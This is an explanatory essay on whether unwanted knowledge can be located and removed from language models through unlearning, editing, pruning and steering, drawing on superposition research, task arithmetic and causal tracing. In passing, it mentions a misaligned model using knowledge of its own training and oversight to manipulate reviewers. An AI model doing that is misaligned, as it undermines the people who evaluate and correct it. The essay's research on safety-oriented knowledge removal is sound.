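# The Separability Assumption in Unlearning, Model Editing, Pruning and Steering

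## What the separability assumption says and which interventions rest on it

The separability assumption is that developers can find an unwanted behavior or body of knowledge inside a trained AI model and remove it without harming the rest of the model. Many proposals for making language models safer depend on this assumption, often implicitly. A language model learns from far more text than anyone could vet, so along with useful knowledge it picks up things its developers don't want it to have, such as steps toward a chemical weapon, a private person's address, an outdated fact, or a habit of flattery. Training a new model on cleaned text is possible but very expensive. A small change to the finished model would be much cheaper, provided it could remove the unwanted part without damaging the rest.

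Developers can filter a model's inputs and outputs instead of removing knowledge from it, but once they publish the weights, anyone can drop the filter (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Removing the knowledge would make the filter unnecessary. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) surveys what researchers hope to remove for this reason: hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity; the weaknesses that jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's safeguards) exploit; values at odds with human preferences; and a model's knowledge of its own training and oversight, which a misaligned model could use to manipulate its reviewers. Barez, Fu and colleagues are doubtful about much of this. They expect unlearning to work best in privacy cases, where the target is a specific set of data points, and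 less well on capabilities, which can arise from many pieces of knowledge that are individually harmless. Much of the hazardous material is also *dual-use knowledge*, which serves legitimate purposes as well as harmful ones. For example, a model that doesn't understand security holes is of little help to an attacker, but it may also fail to notice them in the code it writes for other users.

### Inside a language model

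A neural network is a long calculation whose result depends on numbers called *parameters*, or weights, which nobody sets by hand. A large language model has billions of them. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of *layers*. It then outputs a probability for every possible next token. A *neuron* is a unit in a layer that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a simple nonlinear function to that sum, and outputs a single number. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers the calculation produces for a particular input, so they change with each input while the parameters stay the same.

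Nearly all current language models are transformers, in which each layer has two parts. The attention part moves information between token positions. The other part, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately and seems to do much of the retrieval of facts. Both read from the *residual stream*, a running vector to which every layer adds its output. Leaving out a normalization step, the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues writes this as

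$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has added its output and before the MLP has. The state of the stream at any depth is therefore the original input plus everything the layers have added since, which makes subtraction look easy. The difficulty is that each layer computes its contribution from the whole sum so far. A change at layer 5 alters what layer 6 and all later layers add, for every behavior that passes through them, and the problem is worse if the stream holds more features than it has dimensions (the superposition hypothesis).

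Training begins with random parameters. The model predicts the next token of a text, a loss function measures the error, and an algorithm shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. This repeats over the whole body of training text. No one assigns a fact or a skill to a particular place in the model. *Fine-tuning* continues the same process from the trained parameters on a smaller, chosen dataset.

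### Four kinds of intervention

*Unlearning* usually means further training that raises a model's error on specified material while keeping its error on other material steady. Its main safety purposes are to remove hazardous knowledge, of the kind the WMDP benchmark tests for, and to delete private data.

*Model editing* changes a small set of weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question, such as who heads a government. Its main use is correcting false or outdated facts.

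*Pruning* sets chosen weights or neurons to zero. Engineers have long used it to make networks smaller, and safety researchers use it to remove the weights or neurons that a harmful behavior depends on.

*Steering* adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, so that $h$ becomes $h + \alpha v$, where $v$ is the steering vector and $\alpha$ its strength. It is used to weaken or strengthen traits such as flattery or the readiness to refuse a request, and it does not change the weights.

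A newer line of work starts earlier and trains models so that a capability will be easy to take out later.

### Three claims in one assumption

The separability assumption combines three claims. The *location claim* is that the unwanted behavior depends on an identifiable set of layers, neurons, weights or directions. The *removal claim* is that the intervention eliminates the information behind the behavior rather than only blocking its expression. The *preservation claim* is that everything else the model does stays the same.

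Each claim can fail while the others hold. Resetting every weight to a random number removes the hazardous knowledge without locating it, but destroys the model. Training a model to answer "I don't know" to dangerous questions may preserve nearly everything else it can do, but remove none of the hazardous knowledge. A researcher may find exactly the neurons that a piece of hazardous chemistry depends on, but half of the model's ordinary chemistry may depend on them too. Barez and colleagues (2025) set nearly the same requirements for unlearning, and count them all as significant unsolved problems: accurate identification of the target, removal that nobody can undo, and a comprehensive evaluation of the effects.

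The removal claim needs the most care because successful and failed removal can look identical from outside the model. *Suppression* blocks a behavior's expression while the information stays in the model. *Removal* eliminates the information itself, so that recovering it is as hard as learning it anew. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a model with a database. An administrator can delete a database record because it is stored in a known place, but nobody can identify the parameters that hold one training document. A developer can instead delete the document from the training data and train again, and researchers often treat the resulting *data-filtered model* as the gold standard of removal. Even this doesn't guarantee what the model will output. A model that never saw a copyrighted picture of Spiderman may still draw something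 much like him, because it generalizes from what it did see.

Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning for language models, state the goal mathematically. Let $p^*$ be the output distribution of the data-filtered model and $p_u$ that of the unlearned model. The task is then to find

$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} D(p, p^*)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that a given method can reach and $D$ measures the distance between two distributions. The formula looks only at outputs. A model that carries a hidden instruction to avoid the forgotten topic could score well on it without a single changed weight, and the survey does include prompt-based methods of this sort. So a small distance is compatible with pure suppression. Ren and colleagues sort methods by what their designers intend, and they report growing evidence that many methods intended for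 removal only suppress.

Whether that matters depends on the purpose. Data protection law may demand removal, they argue, whereas keeping harmful content out of a chatbot's answers may need only suppression. For a model with public weights suppression is a much weaker safeguard, since anyone can train the model further. The interventions accordingly lean on the three claims to different degrees:

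| Intervention | Location claim | Removal claim | Preservation claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning by further training | Optional: training can adjust all the weights | Yes, for private data and for hazardous knowledge in public models | Yes |
| Model editing | Yes, in methods that choose the layers first | Only if the aim is deletion; a correction needs just a new answer | Yes, except that related facts should change to match |
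| Pruning | Yes | Yes, if the pruned model is to resist retraining | Yes |
| Steering | Yes, as a direction in the activations | No | Yes, for as long as the vector is on |
| Training for later removal | Decided during training | Yes | Yes |

Pruning a weight by zeroing it destroys whatever that weight held, but Ren and colleagues classify locate-and-prune methods as suppression. This makes sense if other weights hold enough of the same information to bring the behavior back. Steering is the most modest of the interventions because switching off the vector restores the original model. It still relies on the preservation claim, the only claim that all five interventions depend on.

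### The retain–forget trade-off

To act on the assumption, researchers have to express it in data. A *forget set* is data that expresses what should go, such as papers on enhancing viruses. A *retain set* is data that expresses what should stay, such as general biology or ordinary conversation. Many unlearning methods put both into one training objective:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_f + \lambda \mathcal{L}_r$$

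In the simplest version, the forgetting term $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the usual training loss on the forget set with its sign reversed, so training makes the model worse at predicting those texts. The retaining term $\mathcal{L}_r$ is either the usual loss on the retain set or a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions there. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain set counts. Lowering $\lambda$ makes forgetting more thorough but increases the risk of *collateral damage*, the loss of abilities or change in behaviors that the intervention was meant to leave alone. Raising it reduces that risk but may leave the target in place. Running the method at many strengths gives a curve, the *retain–forget trade-off*, which shows how much retained performance is lost for each amount of forgetting.

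An invented example shows how to read such a curve. Models A and B both initially score 65% on a four-option test of hazardous biology, where guessing gives 25%, and 80% on a test of ordinary biology. A developer then applies unlearning to each model at three strengths.

| Hazardous biology | Ordinary biology, model A | Ordinary biology, model B |
|---|---|---|
| 65% (before) | 80% | 80% |
| 45% | 79% | 74% |
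| 35% | 78% | 63% |
| 25% (guessing) | 76% | 45% |

By this measure the target is nearly separable in A, where pushing target accuracy down to guessing lowers ordinary biology accuracy by four points. In B the same result lowers it by 35 points, and just over half of that loss comes as target accuracy falls from 35% to 25%. A developer who stopped early with B could report 74% on ordinary biology, close to A's final 76%, even though B had forgotten less, so a fair comparison holds the amount of forgetting fixed.

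Even A's curve could hide severe damage to one neighboring field. Suppose a tenth of the ordinary biology questions concern virology. A 40-point drop in virology alone would lower the overall score by four points, which is A's whole loss. Mild damage across all of biology could produce the same average. The curve also doesn't show whether the knowledge was removed, since A might score 25% because the knowledge is gone or because something now blocks it. And when one fact answers questions in both tests, as dual-use knowledge does, no method can make the model forget the fact and preserve the answers that depend on it. Part of the slope then comes from the choice of target, regardless of how the model is organized internally.

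### What a lesion can show

The reasoning behind the location claim comes from neurologists, who inferred what parts of the brain do from what patients lost when those parts were damaged. Researchers now apply it to networks by zeroing neurons or weights. In a *single dissociation*, damage to region $i$ impairs behavior $X$ and spares behavior $Y$. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because $X$ may simply be harder than $Y$. If any damage lowers a model's score in advanced chemistry before it affects spelling, then a lesion that impairs chemistry and spares spelling doesn't show where chemistry is located. One remedy is a control with random damage. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) compares the intact model with one that has targeted lesions and one that has random lesions.

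In a *double dissociation*, damage to another region $j$ has the opposite effect, impairing $Y$ and sparing $X$. A difference in difficulty between $X$ and $Y$ can't explain both results, so researchers have traditionally concluded that $i$ and $j$ contribute independently. The pattern is good evidence of separate modules, but not proof. Plaut and Shallice (1993), cited in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), showed that graded damage can produce it even in a small network without separate modules. *Artificial Aphasias* also cautions that removing part of a model can create internal states unlike any that occurred in training, so the resulting deficit may not show what that part normally does.

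Lesions also test only whether a part is *necessary* for a behavior, meaning that the behavior disappears without it. They don't test whether the part is *sufficient*, meaning that the behavior occurs when that part alone is active. Suppose some early neurons help a model recognize that a text is in English. Zeroing them would wreck its answers about nerve agents, so they are necessary for those answers, but they don't store nerve-agent chemistry, and zeroing them would wreck most other answers too. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, recount a well-known demonstration by Jonas and Kording, who disabled every transistor in a simulated microprocessor, one at a time, and checked which video games it could still boot. Some transistors mattered only for particular games, but none was dedicated to a single game. Each carried out a simple function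 that the games used differently, and Jonas and Kording called the results "grossly misleading."

The opposite error is to conclude that a part does nothing because removing it does no harm. Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved a very small network to play the arcade game Space Invaders, where it averaged 337 points against 148 for random play. Silencing one neuron, number 0, barely changed the score, but cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more harm than any other single cut. They also lesioned many combinations of parts and averaged each part's contribution across them. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron in the network. A plausible explanation is that the network could play well without neuron 0 but not when neuron 0 sent the wrong signals. They also found pairs of parts where lesioning one restored what lesioning the other had disrupted. Neurologists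 have seen this in brains and call it the Sprague effect.

Brain researchers had hoped that lesions would show which regions are necessary for a behavior, and that brain scans during a task would show which are sufficient. *How to Characterize the Function of a Brain Region* describes how that hope gave way to the principle of degeneracy, which is that different systems can produce the same behavior. There may therefore be no region that is both necessary and sufficient for it. Language models seem similar. According to the 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of model components and the connections between them) is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variance in a behavior.

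Knocking out a part that is necessary for a behavior stops the behavior, at least for now, but it may also stop much else, and the information may survive elsewhere. Removing the behavior requires disabling every route sufficient to produce it, including backups that lesioning one part at a time never reveals. A good test of the location claim therefore requires more than a deficit. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) searches for parameters that are necessary and sufficient for one fact in one task and also specific to it, so that intervening on them should not affect the same fact in other tasks or other facts in the same task.

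## How a network can share parameters between functions

Training adjusts a network to predict text, and nothing in that process favors keeping a dangerous skill separate from a useful one. The two may depend on the same parameters because they share some knowledge, as hazardous and ordinary chemistry do. Unrelated skills can also overlap if the network has more to represent than it has room for. The cause of the overlap matters for removal, because a larger network might separate unrelated skills but would probably still use many of the same parameters for hazardous and ordinary chemistry.

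### Superposition

A *feature* is a property of the input that a model represents, such as a mention of Martin Luther King. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats each feature $i$ as a direction $W_i$ in the space of activations. If features 1 and 2 are present with strengths $x_1$ and $x_2$, the activation vector is $x_1W_1 + x_2W_2$, and a later layer can read off feature 1 by taking the dot product with $W_1$. Feature 2 doesn't affect the result if the two directions are at right angles. A space of $n$ dimensions can hold only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. So a network that tolerates slight overlaps can represent many more features than it has dimensions, which is called superposition.

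The drawback of overlapping features is *interference*. If the cosine of the angle between two features is 0.1, then one feature at full strength adds 0.1 to the readout of the other. Interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because overlapping features then seldom occur together and a nonlinear step can discard the small false readings. Many features of language are plausibly sparse. For example, most tokens don't refer to Martin Luther King.

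To see whether networks really do this, Elhage and colleagues trained very small ones to squeeze a list of artificial features $x$ into fewer dimensions and then recover it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Here ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, and the loss weights the squared error on each feature by that feature's importance $I_i$. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored more features as they became sparser. When all the features were usually active, it stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

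For a version without the ReLU, the loss is roughly

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(W_j\cdot W_i)^2$$

The first sum falls as more features get a direction of full length. The second sum is interference, and it grows as the directions overlap more. In this linear version, storing more features than dimensions never helps. With a ReLU it can help, because the ReLU sets negative readings caused by interference to zero. Opposite directions therefore add no error as long as only one feature is active, and a negative $b$ can also remove small positive readings. The network switches abruptly from ignoring a feature to storing it in superposition or giving it its own dimension.

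This proves that superposition can happen in networks whose features the researchers chose. Researchers have no list of a language model's features to check against, and Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks."

### What deleting a direction costs

Suppose a developer finds a unit direction $v$ for an unwanted feature and deletes it from the activations, so that $h$ becomes $h' = h - (h\cdot v)\,v$. Let $u$ be the unit direction of a feature the developer wants to keep, at an angle $\theta$ to $v$. If only the wanted feature is active, then $h = u$, and its readout after the deletion is

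$$u\cdot h' = 1-(u\cdot v)^2 = 1-\cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$$

A wanted feature at 90 degrees to the deleted one keeps its full readout. At 60 degrees the cosine is one half, so 75% of the readout remains, and at 30 degrees only 25% does. If five features have unit directions that form a regular pentagon, deleting one leaves its two neighbors, 72 degrees away, with about 90% of their readout and the other two, 144 degrees away, with about 35%. The deleted feature contributes nothing at this point in the network, although a later layer may be able to rebuild it from other information.

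Large models have thousands of dimensions, so features can overlap much less than they do in a pentagon. If the deleted direction has a cosine of 0.05 with the wanted feature, an angle of about 87 degrees, the deletion reduces the wanted feature's readout by only 0.25%. But a capability like designing a pathogen presumably involves many features. If a developer deletes several directions $v_i$ that are at right angles to one another, the losses add up, and the readout of the wanted feature $u$ falls to $1-\sum_i (u\cdot v_i)^2$. A hundred deletions, each with a cosine of 0.05 to $u$, leave 75% of the readout, the same as one deletion at 60 degrees. High dimensionality therefore limits the damage to nearby features much better when the target is narrow than when it is broad.

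This damage shows up only on inputs where the wanted feature is active. Since features are sparse, a general test may contain very few such inputs. The later layers also affect how bad the damage is. Some may work well enough with a signal 25% weaker, while in others the signal may drop below a threshold and vanish.

The same geometry applies to zeroing a neuron, because each neuron is one axis of the activation space. Neurons that fire on several unrelated things are *polysemantic*, and researchers often take them as a sign of superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that they can have other causes, such as features that are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, if two such features each lie at 45 degrees to the same two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other.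 Deleting one feature's direction leaves the other feature intact, whereas zeroing either neuron halves the readout of both. A target may therefore be separable by deleting directions even when it looks entangled at the level of neurons.

Sharing weights doesn't always tie facts together either. A *Hebbian memory* stores pairs of vectors, a key $k_i$ (the question) and an answer $a_i$, by adding one matrix per pair to the same set of weights:

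$$W=\sum_i a_i k_i^\top$$

Every weight can take part in every fact, but subtracting $a_jk_j^\top$ removes fact $j$ and leaves all the other terms unchanged. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, argue that the MLP in a transformer is naturally a memory of this kind. They give a formula that writes chosen facts into an MLP without training, as compactly as information theory allows, and the facts can be edited later. The editing is easier because they wrote the facts in themselves and so know every term, which nobody does for a model trained on ordinary text.

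### Subtracting a skill from the weights

A *task vector* is an attempt to measure one such term from the outside. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a model on a task and subtracted the original weights $\theta_0$ from the new ones, which gives the task vector $\tau$. They then moved the original model the opposite way, to $\theta_0-\alpha\tau$, to make it forget the task. Most of their tests used CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The eight target tasks included recognizing car models, traffic signs and handwritten digits, and the control was ImageNet, a broad collection of labeled photographs. These are the results for the largest CLIP model, averaged over the target tasks:

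| Change to the model | Accuracy on target task | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Training to raise the error on the target | 3.9% | 16.3% |

Ilharco and colleagues gave the random vector the same magnitude as the task vector in each layer. It reduced performance on ImageNet as much as the task vector did but hardly affected the target task, so the task vector's direction carries information about the task. Training to raise error on the target task, with nothing to protect other abilities, severely damaged the model. Subtracting task vectors also worked on the language model GPT-2 Large. A vector trained on toxic comments cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8% when subtracted, while perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on Wikipedia text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9.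 These results support the preservation claim, but output scores alone don't settle the removal claim.

Why does subtraction do so little harm elsewhere? Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, trace it to a property they call *weight disentanglement*. Let $D_t$ be the inputs that belong to task $t$, and assume that no input belongs to two tasks. A model $f$ is weight disentangled for a set of $T$ task vectors if

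$$f\Big(x;\,\theta_0+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t\tau_t\Big)=\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t(x;\alpha_t\tau_t)+g_0(x)$$

where each $g_t$ is zero outside $D_t$, and $g_0$ is zero on the inputs of all the tasks. So even after a developer has added or subtracted several task vectors, the model's function splits into separate parts. Each part depends on one task vector and is active only on that task's data, and the original model's behavior survives everywhere else. With a single subtracted vector, this is the preservation claim in its exact form.

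The definition sets no condition on performance on the target, so a model could satisfy it and forget nothing. The assumption that no input belongs to two tasks is also strong. It holds for photographs of cars and images of digits, but often fails for dual-use knowledge.

To measure how far a model falls short of the ideal, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues take two tasks and compute the *disentanglement error*:

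$$\xi(\alpha_1,\alpha_2)=\sum_{t=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mu_t}\big[\mathrm{dist}\big(f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_t\tau_t),\,f(x;\theta_0+\alpha_1\tau_1+\alpha_2\tau_2)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the distribution of inputs for task $t$, and the distance is 1 if the two predicted labels differ and 0 if they agree. If adding the second vector changes the labels of 4% of the first task's images, and adding the first vector changes the labels of 6% of the second task's images, the error is 0.10. In CLIP, the error was very small near the original weights and grew once both multipliers exceeded 1, so task vectors act independently only over short distances. Randomly initialized networks lacked the property, so pre-training creates it. The error covers only inputs from the two tasks and would not measure damage to a third task.

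How well subtraction works also depends on how the developer obtains the vector. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues replaced the network with its first-order approximation around $\theta_0$, in which the effects of weight changes add, and fine-tuned that instead. They required the edited models to keep at least 95% of their ImageNet accuracy. In the largest CLIP model, ordinary task vectors lowered target accuracy to 18.0% and linearized ones lowered it to 7.9%, with ImageNet accuracy at 72.5% in both cases. However, the developer has to use the linearized model afterwards, and training it can double memory use and take two to three times as long, according to an estimate cited in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026).

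Liu and colleagues look for the cause of disentanglement. To first order, task $j$ leaves task $t$ alone if

$$\tau_j^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x;\theta_0)=0 \quad\text{for all } x\in D_t$$

In words, shifting the weights along $\tau_j$ must not change the output on any input of task $t$. They prove that this holds if the two tasks use entirely different internal features, and concede that real tasks often share some. A shared feature generally makes the product nonzero. As a remedy, their method OrthoReg adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

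$$\sum_l\big\lVert(\Delta W^{(l)})^\top\Delta W^{(l)}-I\big\rVert_F^2$$

where $\Delta W^{(l)}$ is the change to the weights of layer $l$. The penalty pushes the columns of each change toward right angles with one another. Liu and colleagues argue that it thereby pushes the vectors of *different* tasks toward right angles as well, and their measurements on CLIP bear this out. The gains in forgetting were uneven. When they fine-tuned only the attention parts of the largest CLIP model, the penalty lowered target accuracy after subtraction from 24.9% to 14.7%, at a cost of one point on ImageNet. With ordinary fine-tuning it fell from 18.1% to 16.3%. Linearized fine-tuning, already at 8.4%, gained nothing.

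Perpendicular task vectors guarantee less than they seem to, because two random vectors with millions of entries are almost perpendicular anyway. The condition above also concerns the gradient on task $t$'s inputs, while the penalty works on the task vectors. The proof connects the two by treating the gradient as pointing in roughly the same direction as $\tau_t$. Ilharco and colleagues found that most task vectors were nearly perpendicular, but the largest exceptions were among similar tasks, such as reading handwritten digits and reading house numbers. This is more worrying for safety uses, because a developer who removes hazardous virology wants to keep ordinary virology, the task most similar to it. Results on cars and ImageNet probably understate how hard it is to separate the two.

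### The 2026 dispute over neurons

If networks pack unrelated features into the same neurons, examining neurons one at a time is a poor way to find those features. For several years, many researchers therefore relied on sparse autoencoders, which are models trained to rewrite activations as a longer list of rarely active features. Some later evidence favors neurons again. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a model's computation can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with sparse autoencoder features.

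In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, made a much stronger claim. He argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the classic evidence for superposition had been misread, partly by himself. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a car feature that seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they assumed that the network was storing the car there for later neurons to read back. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. Another famous neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), his new explanation is that the neuron detects a V shape common to both.

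Cammarata's most direct evidence comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. When he added architectural improvements from later networks and kept the size and training data the same, 99 to 100% of the last-layer neurons became easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, with one neuron covering many kinds of car. The superposition hypothesis would instead predict neurons that mix unrelated things.

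For language models the evidence is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata counts each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles." He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Many poles that seem to mix jobs look to him like a single job that grew during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy," then "diy," and finally "do it yourself," which doesn't contain "iy." He warns that the percentages depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what one regards as a single job.

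The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied. Given the description, a second model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, though this test was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

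In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic studied what makes neurons fire and what neurons contribute to the output. They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer, and that its output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

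Some researchers were skeptical of the essay. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a pseudonymous commentator, testingthewaters (2026), asked which texts Goodfire's results rest on and proposed testing those results on jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. Requiring such tests seems right to me for any safety use, where unusual inputs matter most.

 

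Goodfire's sparsity figure came from one model. In the most detailed reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token to limit the rise in its loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the necessary share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose with model size in the other three families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, by factors ranging from 1.4 in Granite to about 6 in Qwen3.

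The study also qualifies the original figure because Goodfire had left one always-active expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included that expert, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, compared with 7.8% of the neurons in the other experts. These results don't refute the claim that most neurons have one main function, since a model could need 286,000 neurons that are all easy to describe. A labeling study meant to test the 90% figure is still to come.

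Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expecting the residual stream, but not the neurons, to use the kind of compression Elhage and colleagues described. She argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. If she is right, neurons could be as clean as Cammarata believes, but the projection problem would remain in full because steering and deleting directions usually act on the residual stream.

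### Why readable neurons may still be hard to remove

If nearly every neuron turns out to have one job that can be described briefly, the location claim will be much easier to satisfy, but one job can still serve many purposes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that adds the name "John" to the output, whether the question is about John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, or about who wrote the fourth Gospel. This neuron is easy to describe, but a developer who zeroed it to remove knowledge of the hacking tool would also weaken the answer about the Gospel. Similarly, Cammarata's explanation makes the V-shape detector easier to understand, but removing the detector would still affect how the network recognizes both cats and cars.

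Zeroing the "John" neuron might not even remove the fact, because it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. A developer who knows what each neuron represents therefore still faces the retain–forget trade-off. If they zero only a few of these neurons, the rest can still produce the answer, but zeroing all of them also affects every other fact that draws on the same concepts.

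Sparsity on each token doesn't solve this, because the necessary neurons change from token to token. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 of its roughly 1.3 million neurons for a given token, but those it doesn't need may be essential for the next. Goodfire's result therefore doesn't mean that anyone could permanently delete 92% of the expert neurons. The 2.9% rise in loss is also an average, so loss may rise more on rare text.

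A description of when a neuron fires doesn't show whether the model has another route to the same answer. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it, which readable neurons helped them discover.

The more realistic benefit of readable neurons may be that they help developers predict which other abilities an edit would damage. If most of the neurons behind a hazardous skill also support ordinary medical skills, a developer can learn this before removing anything, and can look for a narrower target or choose another safeguard. These predictions would still need checking against experiments that vary only the amount of sharing, since two skills can use the same neuron without depending on it equally.

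## Whether locating knowledge helps to remove it

Finding where a model stores a piece of knowledge could help a developer remove it in two ways. Changing fewer weights might do less collateral damage, and changing the weights that hold the knowledge might make it harder to recover. Researchers have tested both ideas mostly on facts, which have clear right answers. They have found little evidence that locating knowledge reduces collateral damage, and somewhat more that it makes the removed knowledge harder to recover.

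### Causal tracing

The best-known way to locate a fact is *causal tracing*. Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced it in 2022 along with ROME, a method that rewrites a fact by changing one weight matrix. Causal tracing corrupts the model's input, restores one part of the calculation, and measures how much of the right answer returns. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of", it works like this:

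1. Run the model on the prompt and save its activations. In an example that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, the model assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" and run the model again. The probability of "Seattle" falls to 0.001.
3. Run the noisy prompt once more, but at one token position and one layer, put back the vector saved in step 1. Let the later layers compute as usual.
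4. Record the new probability of "Seattle", and repeat for every position and layer.

If the fact has subject $s$, relation $r$ and answer $o$, the effect of restoring the vector $v_{t,\ell}$ at position $t$ and layer $\ell$ is

$$p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r, v_{t,\ell}) - p(o \mid s_{\text{noise}}, r)$$

If restoring one vector raised the probability of "Seattle" to 0.5, its effect would be 0.499, or 54% of the probability lost to the noise. Researchers usually restore five or ten neighboring layers together.

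Tracing comes close to testing sufficiency, because it measures whether restoring one clean state is enough to recover the answer. But it locates information in the *activations*, whereas an edit changes the weights. Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in the early-to-middle MLP layers, at the last token of the subject, and designed ROME to edit those layers.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

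An average over many facts doesn't show whether a developer can use the trace of one fact to decide where to edit it. To test this, Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, already answered correctly. They traced each fact, then used ROME to replace the true answer with a false one at each of nine layers. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

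At layer 6, ROME's default, edits worked slightly less well for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effects raised this to 94.8%.

ROME may edit too well for this to be a hard test, since its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, including erasing a fact by lowering the probability of the true answer. Across all these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2%. Even when they designed the editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible, a developer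 would have done better to ignore the tracing results and always edit an early-to-middle layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that edits can work at layers where tracing finds no sign of the fact because a change at one layer can override what many other layers add to the residual stream. If so, tracing could correctly identify where the model carries a fact and still be a poor guide to where to change it. Their results refute the idea that a strong tracing effect identifies the best layer to edit, at least for short factual prompts in the two fairly small models they tested. The results don't refute tracing as a description of the model, and Hase and colleagues credit it with showing that the last token of the subject matters.

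If the override explanation is right, developers also can't conclude from a successful edit that a fact has been removed. Suppose a model stores a fact at layer 18 and an edit at layer 6 overrides it. The edit gets a high score, but the weights at layer 18 are unchanged. Such an edit may be good enough for correcting an outdated fact, even though it doesn't delete the old one.

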